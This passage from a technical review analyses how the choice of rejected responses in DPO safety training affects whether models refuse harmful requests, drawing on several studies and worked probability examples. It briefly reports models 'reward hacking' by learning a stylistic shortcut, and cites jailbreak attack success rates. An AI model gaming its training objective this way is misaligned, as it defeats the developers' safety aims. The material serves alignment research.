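This remedy is awkward for safety training because it first teaches the model to write the harmful answers. Ren acknowledges the risk and suggests running SFT on a variety of acceptable answers instead, so that the model's predictions are less peaked when DPO starts. Sampling the negatives from the model avoids the problem, because the model already gives those answers some probability.

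Another option is to weaken the push on unlikely negatives. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that DPO's own weight fades too slowly to do this. They are most concerned about pairs for which $\sigma(\beta m)$ is between 0.8 and 0.99, which corresponds to margins of about 14 to 46 when $\beta=0.1$. The model already separates these pairs well, but the remaining updates can still cause squeezing. Their method multiplies the rejected response's term in the margin by

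$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l)-\ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the model's average log-probability per token for the rejected response, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is a threshold, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. A negative far below the threshold gets a weight near 0, and one far above it gets a weight near 1. Unlike DPO's ordinary weight, this one does favour on-policy negatives from the first step.

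Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 72-billion-parameter model that reads images. Its score on MMMU, a test of questions about images, was 70.2 before training, 71.1 after ordinary DPO and 74.6 after the new method. The method also changed the SFT stage and relied mainly on on-policy negatives, so the comparison with ordinary DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the new weight, although in the paper's ablations most of the gain came from that weight. When a foreign negative is very unlikely, the method does little more than train on the chosen response. The four-answer example suggests that almost nothing would be lost by this.

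### What the loss leaves undecided

Even without squeezing, the DPO loss says nothing directly about responses outside the pair. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate this with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first response beats the second. If the trained model gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

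$$\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

This reaches its minimum when $b=0$, for any positive $a$. A model that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, even though 90% of the time it produces a response that is absent from the data and that the reference model would never give. PPO can't arrive at that model, because its penalty for diverging from the reference model rules out any response the reference model gives zero probability.

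The counterexample helps prove a more general theorem. Every model that PPO can reach by perfectly optimising a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot reach some of the models that minimise the DPO loss. DPO's solutions therefore include those in which PPO exploits mistakes in a reward model.

The same argument applies when a pair consists of a refusal and a foreign guide, because the model's own guide is then the third response. The loss can reach its minimum with the refusal at a probability of 0.1 and the model's own guide at 0.9. If the model's own guide is the rejected response, the loss reaches its minimum only if that guide's probability is zero. On-policy negatives therefore rule out the solution that matters most. However, a real model can word the same guide in countless other ways, and a finite set of pairs can't cover them all.

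The theorem describes which models minimise the loss, but training may never reach the bad ones. In the four-answer example, continued DPO on the foreign pair raises the refusal's probability towards 1, because no update changes the logit of the model's own guide. Training can reach the bad solution only when shared parameters let an update on one response change the logit of another. Xu and colleagues tested this with small neural networks, using eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely. The problem can therefore arise in ordinary training, but the experiment doesn't show how often it does in large models.

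### Does the push-down take over?

Yan and colleagues similarly criticize the theorem for describing the end of training but not the path there. They propose that three things happen during training, which they call the "3D-properties": the rejected response's probability drops drastically, DPO degrades into merely suppressing the rejected response, and probability disperses to responses outside the data.

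Their argument starts from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi^+$ for the chosen response and $\pi^-$ for the rejected one:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi^-}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi^+}=-\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}.$$

With the refusal at 0.30, the ratio's magnitude is 0.5 for the model's own guide and 300 for the foreign one. As $\pi^-$ approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit, while the derivative for the chosen response approaches zero. On this account, on-policy negatives delay the problem but don't remove it, because they start with a higher probability.

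The ratio of 300 overstates the imbalance because training adjusts parameters, not probabilities. A given change in a logit barely changes a very small probability, which offsets the large derivative. In the four-answer example, the two logits move by equal amounts whatever the starting probabilities. Yan and colleagues find in an appendix that, for individual tokens, the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses are also similar in size. They maintain that the imbalance still matters over whole responses, but the formula alone doesn't establish this.

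In their toy model, the chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it to responses outside the data. This effect was mildest when both responses in the pair started out likely, and there the best response peaked at a probability of about 0.6. The toy model was trained on the same few examples for hundreds of epochs, whereas DPO on a language model often runs for only one.

Their experiment on mathematics problems is more informative, because it varies the sources of the chosen and rejected responses separately. The models were Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B. The 33B model wrote the "own" responses, and GPT-4 chose the best and worst of eight attempts. The "other" chosen responses were the dataset's solutions, and the "other" rejected responses came from a small Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets.

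| Combination (chosen/rejected) | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| own/own | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| other/own | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| own/other | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| other/other | 26.8 | 46.6 |

With the chosen responses held fixed, negatives written by the model itself worked better than negatives from elsewhere in three of four comparisons. When the model had also written the chosen responses, its own negatives were 9 points better for the 13B model and 3 points better for the 33B model. When the chosen responses came from the dataset, the model's own negatives were 6 points better for the 13B model and 2 points worse for the 33B model. A model's own negatives thus seem to help, but more reliably when it also wrote the chosen responses.

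Two features of the design weaken the comparison. The 13B model's "own" data came from the 33B model, a larger model in the same family, although the 13B model gave similar probabilities to both responses in those pairs. GPT-4 also selected the models' own negatives because they were poor responses, while the Qwen responses were used as negatives because Qwen was a weak model. Better labels may therefore explain some of the gap.

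The probabilities that Yan and colleagues recorded before and after training only partly fit their theory. Rejected responses lost the least probability in the own/own runs, as the theory predicts. But for the 13B model, the largest fall, about 0.31 in average log-probability per token, came with other/own pairs, whose negatives were also on-policy. That run still scored higher than both runs with off-policy negatives. The chosen responses lost probability in the own/own runs, which gave the best results, and gained it in all the others, so a fall in their probability is not a reliable sign of bad training.

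The records also show how a pair's weight can shrink to almost nothing when the rejected response comes from another model. For the 33B model, own/other training lowered the log-probability of the rejected responses by 0.31 per token, against 0.004 for own/own training. Over a 200-token answer, with the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1, these averages would leave an own/other pair with a weight of about 0.002 and an own/own pair still near one half. Yet the own/other run didn't improve the model's mathematics. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to make Qwen's style of writing less likely, which was easy and widened the margin but had little to do with solving problems. The equivalent in safety training would be a model that learns to avoid another model's phrasing but still gives harmful answers in its own.

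Yan and colleagues also tried weakening the push-down directly, by giving the rejected response a smaller $\beta$ than the chosen one. Lowering the rejected response's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.08 raised the 33B model's full-mark rate by only 0.2 points on one mathematics test and 1 point on the other. In a separate poetry task, scores fell when they lowered it further, so the push-down was evidently helping.

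### How much do negatives shape the final model?

The squeezing account implies that negatives help determine a model's final behaviour. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, doubt that this follows from the analysis of a single update. They trained models to completion and collected the final models' answers to prompts outside the training set. At earlier checkpoints, they split the gradient into its push-up and push-down halves and calculated whether each half would make those final answers more or less likely. A positive score means that a half was moving the model towards its final behaviour.

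With an unlearning method that uses only negatives, the push-down had a positive score throughout training, as squeezing would suggest. But with DPO, on new prompts from the same general preference dataset as the training data, the push-up moved the model towards its final answers and the push-down had no clear effect of that kind. On prompts from another dataset, the push-up moved the model towards its final answers early in training while the push-down worked against it, and later their roles reversed. The pattern appeared in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B.

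These findings cast doubt on the idea that rejected responses steer DPO from beginning to end, but the negatives still matter. Wang and colleagues found that the models' win rates on a helpfulness test fell when they removed the push-down from the early phase, in which it was opposing the final answers. They interpret the early push-down as a restraint that stops the push-up from going too far.

The four-answer example suggests that the source of the negative should affect this score. Pushing down the model's own guide makes the refusal more likely, while pushing down the foreign guide makes it less likely. If the final model refuses, the push-down half should score positive in the first case and negative in the second. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary DPO on data from other models, so the example would predict the early opposition they observed.

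Their online DPO run counts against that simple explanation. Qwen3-1.7B generated new pairs before each of 240 updates, and a reward model ranked them. The push-down still opposed the final answers at first, and its score became positive only by step 120. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether the data is on-policy doesn't by itself determine what each half of the update does. But this was a single run, and they computed the scores at every checkpoint from the same 500 pairs, drawn from all of training, so many of the pairs were somewhat off-policy for the checkpoint being tested.

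All of these DPO runs used helpfulness data. The score is less suited to safety training because it tracks the answers that the final model typically gives, while safety training also aims to remove answers that the model gives only occasionally. A negative could eliminate a rare harmful answer while barely changing the probability of the final model's typical answer.

Wang and colleagues used this change of roles to improve DPO, modifying it to emphasise the push-up early in training and the push-down later. For Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary DPO beat the SFT model in 72% of comparisons, and several versions of the modified schedule did so in 84% to 88%. If safety training works the same way, negatives have most of their influence late in a run, when any that the developer sampled at the start are least like what the model would now write.

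## What makes one harmful response a harder negative than another, and does that help?

A developer with several harmful answers to the lock question has to choose which one to train against. A common recommendation is to use a "hard" negative, a wrong answer that is close to the right one, because a model learns little from obvious mistakes. But researchers measure closeness in different ways, so a response that is hard by one measure can be easy by another.

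### Three meanings of "hard"

A harmful response can be a hard negative because the model is likely to write it, because it resembles the chosen response in wording and style, or because the model still ranks it above the chosen response. Each pair in this table is hard in only one of these senses.

| Rejected response | Chosen response | Likely | Similar | Misranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a guide the model sometimes writes | a short refusal it writes far more often | yes | no | no |
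| another model's copy of that refusal, with a lock-picking tip added at the end | the same refusal without the tip | no | yes | no |
| another model's five-word harmful reply | a person's hundred-word refusal | no | no | yes |

The last pair is misranked only because longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. A model can assign a higher probability to a five-word harmful response than to a hundred-word refusal while being unlikely to write either. DPO's margin reduces this problem, but it starts at zero for every pair, so it can't rank them until the model has had some training.

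A model's own harmful answer is usually likely, since sampling returns answers in proportion to their probability. If the chosen response comes from the same model, the two also tend to share vocabulary, length and formatting, which leaves compliance as the main difference between them. A refusal written by a person or another model is usually much less similar to the harmful answer. The harmful answer can still be unlikely, for instance if the developer found it once in a thousand samples or used a jailbreak to get it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes both jailbreak templates and a more direct method, in which developers give models the plain request and use a classifier to pick out harmful answers. Only the direct method shows that the source model gives such answers to the plain request.

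How harmful a response is and how hard it is as a negative are separate properties. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes choosing the most harmful candidate as the negative. The model may be unlikely to produce that response, and it may have little in common with the refusal and already rank far below it.

### Should training use hard pairs or drop them?

*HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) favours hard negatives, defined as rejected responses whose reward scores are close to the chosen response's. The method samples one negative per training step from several candidates, and picks higher-scoring candidates more often. After training on HH-RLHF, the average reward margin was 89% larger than with DPO and other methods, and 83% larger when the models were tested on a PKU safety dataset. But the method is designed to widen this margin, and a model can separate two given responses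 without producing fewer harmful ones.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend dropping the hardest pairs. They trained DPO models on half of a general preference dataset and used the loss on the other half to measure difficulty. A high loss means the trained model barely separates the two responses or ranks them wrongly. Across four models and two datasets, training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs worked better than training on all of them. Ordering these easy pairs by difficulty added little.

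To test whether hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40%. This didn't help, which suggests that most of the labels weren't backwards, though it doesn't rule out pairs in which neither response is clearly better. They argue that the pairs were too hard for the models. In their tests, a 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and a 14-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 81%.

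Both recommendations can be right, because a model may easily learn to tell apart two responses with similar reward scores. Neither study measured how likely the model was to write the negative response, which is what on-policy sampling changes most directly.

Zhang and colleagues, whose method gives less weight to unlikely negatives, ran ablations on image captioning that suggest very unlikely negatives hurt performance. The full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. The score fell to 137.4 when extremely unlikely negatives were no longer filtered out, but only to 141.5 when a fixed weight replaced the adaptive one. The larger drop is puzzling because the adaptive weight should already have suppressed those negatives. It also makes the filtering look more important than the adaptive weight, to which Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain.

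Zhang and colleagues then compared two sources of negatives. In the main experiments, GPT-4o made small changes to a correct caption, so the negatives were off-policy but very similar to the chosen response. For the comparison, the model generated five captions by beam search, which looks for highly probable outputs, and the negative was picked at random from those that differed from the human caption. Ordinary DPO scored 137.2 with the edited captions and 135.5 with the model's own. The SFT model had scored 136.8, so training on its own negatives made it slightly worse.

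The paper attributes this to beam search producing more "easy negatives". But captions from beam search should be hard by the paper's own measure, average log-probability per token. They may be easy only in the sense that they differ from the human caption in obvious ways. The labels could also explain the result, because a good caption could become a negative just because its wording differed from the human one. The result is a counterexample to the idea that a model's own outputs always make better negatives, but it doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of label quality.

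### Ordering safety pairs from easy to hard

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested difficulty directly on safety data. They started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose built-in refusals had been stripped out. Each model first answered every training prompt. A separate sentence encoder then turned that answer, the safe response and the unsafe response into vectors, and the researchers computed

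$$m=\cos(\text{own answer},\text{safe})-\cos(\text{own answer},\text{unsafe}).$$

A high $m$ means the model's answer is already closer to the safe response, so the pair is easy. A low or negative $m$ marks a hard pair. $m$ is mainly a rough test of whether the model tends to write something like the rejected response. It doesn't measure how similar the two responses in the pair are.

The pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, so the negatives were off-policy. Kumar and colleagues first used GPT-4o-mini to keep only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. GPT-4o-mini classified 82% of the chosen responses in their PKU-SafeRLHF data as unsafe and 87% of the rejected responses in their HH-RLHF data as safe.

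The method, Staged-Competence, sorts the remaining pairs into three groups and trains on the easiest group first. Within each group, it samples from a pool that begins with the easiest pairs and gradually grows. After each group, the current model becomes the new reference model. The table compares this method with simpler schedules by the rate of harmful responses, averaged over three models and three benchmarks whose prompts differ from the training data.

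| Method | Order of pairs | Reference model | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | random | fixed | 23.5 |
| Sequential | easy to hard | fixed | 19.3 |
| Curri-DPO | three groups, random within each | updated | 19.1 |
| Sqrt-Competence | growing pool | fixed | 13.9 |
| Staged-Competence | three groups, growing pool within each | updated | 9.9 |

Staged-Competence cut harmful responses by 13.6 points relative to standard DPO, with drops of about 25 points for Qwen and 8 for each of the other two models. It also lowered the average attack success rate across five kinds of jailbreak from 37.4% to 20.9%.

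Every method drew on the same fixed pairs, so the study doesn't test whether harder negatives are better. Sequential changes only the order, and it accounts for about 4 of the 13.6 points. The growing pool also changes how often training uses each pair. Let $d$ be a pair's difficulty rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and let $s$ be the fraction of training completed. The pool contains roughly the pairs with $d\le\sqrt{s}$. If training samples evenly from the pool, it uses a pair

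$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}}=2(1-d)$$

times as often as random shuffling would. The easiest pairs appear about twice as often as usual, and the hardest hardly at all. In Sqrt-Competence this applies to the whole dataset, so much of its gain could come from avoiding the hardest pairs, as Gao and colleagues' results would suggest. In Staged-Competence it applies within each group, so the hardest third still gets its full share of training.

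Two further runs would help separate these explanations. One would train from hard to easy, and the other would use each pair as often as the growing pool does but in random order. Kumar and colleagues ran neither, but their results do show that a better schedule can make off-policy negatives much more effective without sampling new ones.

Better ranking explains little of the improvement. On held-out pairs, standard DPO already gave the safe response a higher probability than the unsafe one 84% to 89% of the time, and Staged-Competence raised this by only 1 to 3 points.

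Data quality may have mattered more than the schedule. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails. After standard DPO on these pairs, Llama gave harmful responses 72% of the time, compared with 22% after training on the cleaned data. Staged-Competence lowered Llama's rate only from 72% to 66%, although it helped Qwen far more. The two datasets also differ in prompts and the number of pairs per prompt, so label noise may not explain the whole difference.

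### Different mistakes from the same model

On-policy negatives also differ from one another. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B as a safety classifier that judges whether a user's request is harmful. The classifier describes what the user is trying to do, then labels the request. For each request, the chosen response was a person's description and label, and the rejected response came from the model.

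The researchers sampled ten descriptions per request from the model after SFT, then had the model label each one. In one kind of negative, a mistaken description led to the wrong label. In the other, the label was right but the description misrepresented the user's goal, according to a judge model. The second kind is closer to the chosen response because only the description is wrong.

The table gives average F1 on five benchmarks. F1 combines the share of harmful requests the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and higher is better.

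| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.792 |
| DPO, wrong label | 0.812 |
| DPO, right label but wrong description | 0.809 |
| DPO, both kinds mixed | 0.794 |
| DPO, wrong labels first, then wrong descriptions | 0.804 |

Combining wrong-label and wrong-description negatives brought no gain over using either alone. But each DPO score comes from the best of ten runs, selected on separate validation data. Each run used a fresh set of samples from the same model. Averaged over all ten, wrong-label negatives scored 0.795 and wrong-description negatives 0.786, with standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.013. On average, wrong-label negatives barely improved on SFT, and wrong-description negatives did worse than SFT. Scores varied about as much between sample sets as between types of mistake, so the lower score for the mixture may also be due to chance.

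Labelling errors may have weakened the wrong-description negatives. In a check of 100 examples, a human expert agreed with only 72% of the judge's decisions to reject a description. The other 28% would have trained the model to avoid descriptions that the expert found acceptable.

*DT-Guard* (2026) reports a gain from choosing hard prompts instead of particular kinds of mistake. Its developers took requests that their classifier judged correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one. DPO on these pairs raised average F1 from 0.864 to 0.878. Both attempts came from the classifier itself, so the result concerns matched pairs as much as hard negatives. The developers used SFT for requests that the classifier never judged correctly, because there was no correct attempt to pair.

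### The case that the chosen response matters more

Negatives may not deserve this much attention. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the chosen response largely determines the result. In its experiments, a reward model ranked five responses to each prompt from best to worst, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model was trained on different combinations of them. The table shows the range of win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two prompt datasets.

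| What varied | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected response, with the best response always chosen | 19.2–20.9% | 33.6–36.5% |
| Chosen response, with the worst response always rejected | 15.2–20.9% | 25.8–36.5% |

Changing the chosen response made three to four times as much difference. On both datasets the worst response was the most useful negative, so there was no sign that negatives closer in quality to the chosen response helped. Another experiment kept the chosen responses identical and replaced the negatives with worse ones, which raised win rates by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

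The paper also derives the model that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are their distributions, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Where chosen responses almost never occur, the ratio is close to zero for a wide range of negatives, so changing the negatives there has little effect. But if neither distribution covers the model's own guide, the ratio there is zero divided by zero, so the formula leaves it undetermined, as the loss does.

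A second result concerns on-policy negatives directly. Suppose the chosen responses stay fixed and training samples each negative from the current model. For small $\beta$, every pair has a weight of about one half, so the average push-down is proportional to

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=0.$$

The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the model gives it therefore has no net effect, so the training amounts to SFT on the chosen responses plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. The experiments fit this prediction fairly well. Online DPO of this kind won 19.0% of comparisons on one dataset and 37.6% on the other, compared with 18.7% and 35.8% for further SFT.

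One of the paper's results is less favourable to this view. Replacing 10% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs that included one of the model's own responses raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger change than any from varying the quality of the negatives. The published procedure uses the model's best attempt as the chosen response if it outscores the original one, and as the rejected response otherwise. The gain may therefore come from better chosen responses, more on-policy negatives or both.

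### Does this carry over to safety?

The chosen response probably matters in safety training too. If it is harmful, the pair will not be good for teaching a model to refuse, whichever negative is used. GPT-4o-mini judged most of the chosen responses in Kumar and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF data to be harmful.

The finding that negatives matter little is less likely to apply to safety training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used general tests of conversation, knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. For these tasks, a rejected response is usually a poorer attempt at the same task, and the score reflects average performance. A fall in harmful answers from 5% to 1% would matter a great deal for safety but would hardly change a general win rate.

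The argument that the push-down cancels also depends on accepting every sample as a negative, including refusals. Safety pairs normally keep only the harmful samples. Let $H$ be the set of harmful answers and $P(H)$ the probability that the model gives one of them. The average push-down is then proportional to

$$\sum_{y\in H}\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{P(H)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{\nabla P(H)}{P(H)}=\nabla\log P(H).$$

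This no longer cancels, and it directly lowers the model's total probability of giving a harmful answer, which is what safety training is meant to do. SFT on refusals can only lower that probability indirectly, by making refusals more likely.

The equation holds only if the negatives come from the current model and the judge labels them correctly. With older samples or wrong labels, training lowers the probability of a different mix of answers.

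## What happens to safety when only the source of the pairs changes?

*More is Less*, by Wang and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence. It gave six models the same prompts and the same training but built the preference pairs in seven ways. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 16% of the test prompts after training on pairs of its own responses, and to 64% after training on the worst of the other datasets. But the datasets also differed in how the responses were ranked. For some, annotators or a reward model had compared the two responses, while for others the trained model's answer automatically counted as the worse one.

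### Seven ways to build the pairs

The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 7 or 8 billion parameters. After SFT, Wang and colleagues trained each one with DPO for three epochs on 10,000 pairs, using the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts every time.

In three of the datasets, the chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the original dataset, where annotators had preferred it to another response. The researchers paired it with an answer from the model being trained and marked that answer as rejected without comparing the two. This section calls that method direct pairing.

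For two more datasets, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from one of two pools of model responses. The smaller pool came from six models of similar size, including the one being trained, and the larger pool added GPT-4o and four bigger open models. Another dataset kept the original human-labelled pairs. In the own/own dataset, the reward model picked the best and worst of the trained model's responses.

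The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, by GPT-4o's scores on 100 AdvBench prompts.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Who compared them | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| own best | own worst | reward model | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14.3 |
| best of eleven-model pool | worst of the pool | reward model | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22.2 |
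| dataset's preferred response | dataset's other response | annotators | 27 | 25 | 41 | 25.7 |
| best of six-model pool | worst of the pool | reward model | 26 | 17 | 40 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o's | own | nobody | 56 | 52 | 66 | 53.8 |
| larger open model's | own | nobody | 50 | 62 | 68 | 54.8 |
| dataset's preferred response | own | nobody | 64 | 56 | 68 | 56.5 |

Training on pairs of a model's own responses gave the lowest rate on all six models. On every model, all three direct-pairing datasets did worse, with higher rates than any of the other four. This was surprising because GPT-4o and the larger models are supposed to be better teachers for a 7-billion-parameter model than the model itself.

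The source of the pairs hardly affected general ability. Wang and colleagues separately trained models on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested them on five benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56% and 58% depending on the method used to build the pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 63% with every method.

Some individual scores changed more than the averages. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 47% after training on the original pairs. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was about 10 points higher than with the original pairs. These runs used different data from the safety runs, so they don't show how the safety training affected general ability.

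### The case that models learned a shortcut

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of direct pairing to style. When a model's own responses are paired with GPT-4o's, for example, the model can satisfy the DPO loss by favouring GPT-4o's style, whether or not the content is safe. They call this reward hacking, the usual term for meeting a training objective without doing what its designers wanted.

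The training curves fit this account. With GPT-4o's responses set against the model's own, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. With own pairs it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A pair's loss is $L=-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, so its weight in the update is

$$\sigma(-\beta m)=1-e^{-L}.$$

At a loss of 0.01, the weight is about 0.01, compared with 0.5 at the start. The model could therefore have learned very little from the GPT-4o pairs after the first few steps, even though training went on for three epochs.

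The safety results don't include the models' ASR after SFT but before DPO, so they don't show whether direct pairing made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer. If ASR was already around 55%, the shortcut only kept DPO from improving safety. If it was 30%, DPO made the models less safe.

Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It scores a text by a weighted sum of its features, so it can pick up only fairly simple differences. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly all chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0. On each model's own pairs, the scores overlapped much more. Across the six models and the different datasets, ASR was lowest where the classifier separated the two sides moderately well and high where they were very easy to separate. ASR was also somewhat above its lowest level where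 the two sides were hard to separate, perhaps because those pairs differed little in safety or had contradictory labels.

The pattern is suggestive, but an ideal safety dataset would also be easy to separate, because it would pair clear refusals with working harmful guides. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the classifier relied on style or on safety. A better test would apply the classifier trained on GPT-4o pairs to the trained model's own refusals and harmful answers. If the classifier had learned only style, it would label both as rejected.

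Separability does not measure distribution mismatch either. Sun and colleagues measured mismatch on 2,000 general prompts and found that all their starting models tended to assign higher probabilities to their own responses than to the dataset's. But a mismatch does not necessarily produce a shortcut if the chosen and rejected responses come from the same sources, as in *Nemotron 3 Nano*. Its developers filtered candidates from all five outside models for safety, then randomly picked one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt.

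### Controls for length, format and relevance

If the models were exploiting a shortcut, removing it should lower the ASR. Wang and colleagues tried removing it from the dataset that paired the annotators' preferred responses with the trained model's own. The starting ASR was 51%, which matches the figure for Llama-2-7B.

- **Length.** The model's own responses to the safety prompts were much longer than the dataset's, so it could have learned simply to write less. After the researchers matched the average lengths of the two sides, the ASR was 49%.
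- **Format.** The model's own responses contained leftover speaker labels, input markers and list symbols. With these removed, the ASR was 60%.
- **Relevance.** GPT-4 rated how closely each response addressed its prompt. With only equally relevant pairs in the dataset, the ASR was 53%.

None of these changes helped. With 100 prompts per run, even the rise from 51% to 60% could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were exploiting something subtler.

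The controls don't fully rule out the three features, however. Matching average lengths still allows large differences within individual pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes a stricter rule that drops any pair in which one response has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. The researchers also tried the controls one at a time, so a model could have relied on whichever differences remained. And they didn't apply the controls to the GPT-4o pairs, which had supplied the original evidence for a shortcut.

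The problem may not have been a shortcut. None of the three controls checked whether the rejected response was harmful.

### Were the rejected answers harmful?

Across the seven datasets, the average ASR was between 14% and 28% when annotators or a reward model had compared the two responses, and between 54% and 57% when nobody had. Moving from direct pairing to the eleven-model pool closed about four-fifths of the gap between direct pairing and the model's own pairs, even though ten of the eleven models were outside ones. Whether the responses had been compared may therefore have mattered more than where they came from.

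All three of the direct-pairing datasets had on-policy negatives. Whatever explains their poor results, a model's own responses are plainly not sufficient as negatives.

Two of the methods differ almost only in the negative. Both use the annotators' preferred response as the chosen one, but one pairs it with the dataset's other response and the other with the trained model's own answer. ASR was 27 to 37 points higher with the model's own answer on all six models. Taken at face value, this would mean that on-policy negatives make safety training much worse.

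But more than the source changed. Annotators had judged the dataset's negative to be worse than the chosen response, while nobody had checked the model's own answer. The dataset's two responses also came from closely related Alpaca models, so they were probably more similar in style. A fair test would need checked answers from the trained model. It would also help to test the opposite pairing, which none of the seven methods uses, with one of the model's own safe responses as the chosen one and an outside answer as the negative.

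Unchecked negatives can do real harm, as the imaginary model with four possible answers to the lock question illustrates. Suppose its own refusal has a probability of 0.30 and its own guide 0.60, as before, but replace the foreign guide with a foreign refusal, perhaps GPT-4o's, that has a probability of 0.001. A developer samples the model's answer, happens to get the refusal, and marks it as rejected because GPT-4o's refusal is the chosen response. An update that raises the foreign refusal's logit by 1 and lowers the model's own by 1 has these effects:

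| Answer | Before | After, with own refusal rejected | After, with own guide rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own refusal | 0.300 | 0.136 | 0.482 |
| Own guide | 0.600 | 0.739 | 0.355 |
| Foreign refusal | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Other reply | 0.099 | 0.122 | 0.159 |

Training on the pair with the rejected refusal makes the model more likely to explain how to open the lock. The pair still looks like a reasonable safety example because its chosen response declines the request, and its margin widens by 2, as it would for a correctly labelled pair.

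Over many prompts, direct pairing produces both kinds of update. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that pushing down an unfiltered sample of the model's current answers has no effect on average, and direct pairing begins with roughly such a sample. At first, then, these runs should only imitate the outside responses. As the model changes, the stored answers no longer represent its current ones, and the push-down acts mostly against its earlier way of writing. The negatives do not specifically target harmful answers at any stage.

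Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected answers were refusals, so we don't know how often this happened. After SFT on safety data, the models may well have refused some of the prompts. The chosen answers could be faulty too, as they usually were in Kumar and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF data. In that case, some pairs favoured a harmful answer over the model's own refusal. But that can't explain the poor results with GPT-4o's responses, since GPT-4o probably refused most of the clearly harmful requests.

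Wang and colleagues describe a variant that would help identify the cause, but the results tables don't include it. It keeps the responses from GPT-4o or a larger model and from the model in training, and uses a reward model to decide which is better. The likely cause would be unchecked labels if the ASR then fell below 30%, or the difference in style if it stayed near 55%. Chosen responses from an outside source can still work with the model's own negatives, as they do in the safety dataset Egida.

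### How much could be chance?

The gap of roughly 40 points between direct pairing and own pairs is far too large to be sampling error. The gaps between own pairs and the other checked datasets are less secure. Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 16% with own pairs and 26% with the six-model pool. If we treat the two sets of 100 answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16\times0.84}{100}+\frac{0.26\times0.74}{100}}\approx0.057,$$

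which gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The 10-point difference could be chance. The 14-point advantage over the eleven-model pool is only just outside its margin of error.

All six models did better on safety when trained on their own pairs than on pairs from the eleven-model pool, though the difference was only 2 or 3 points for three of them. If the two sources were equally good, one or the other would win all six comparisons about 3% of the time. The average advantage of own pairs was about 8 points, with a margin of error of about 4.

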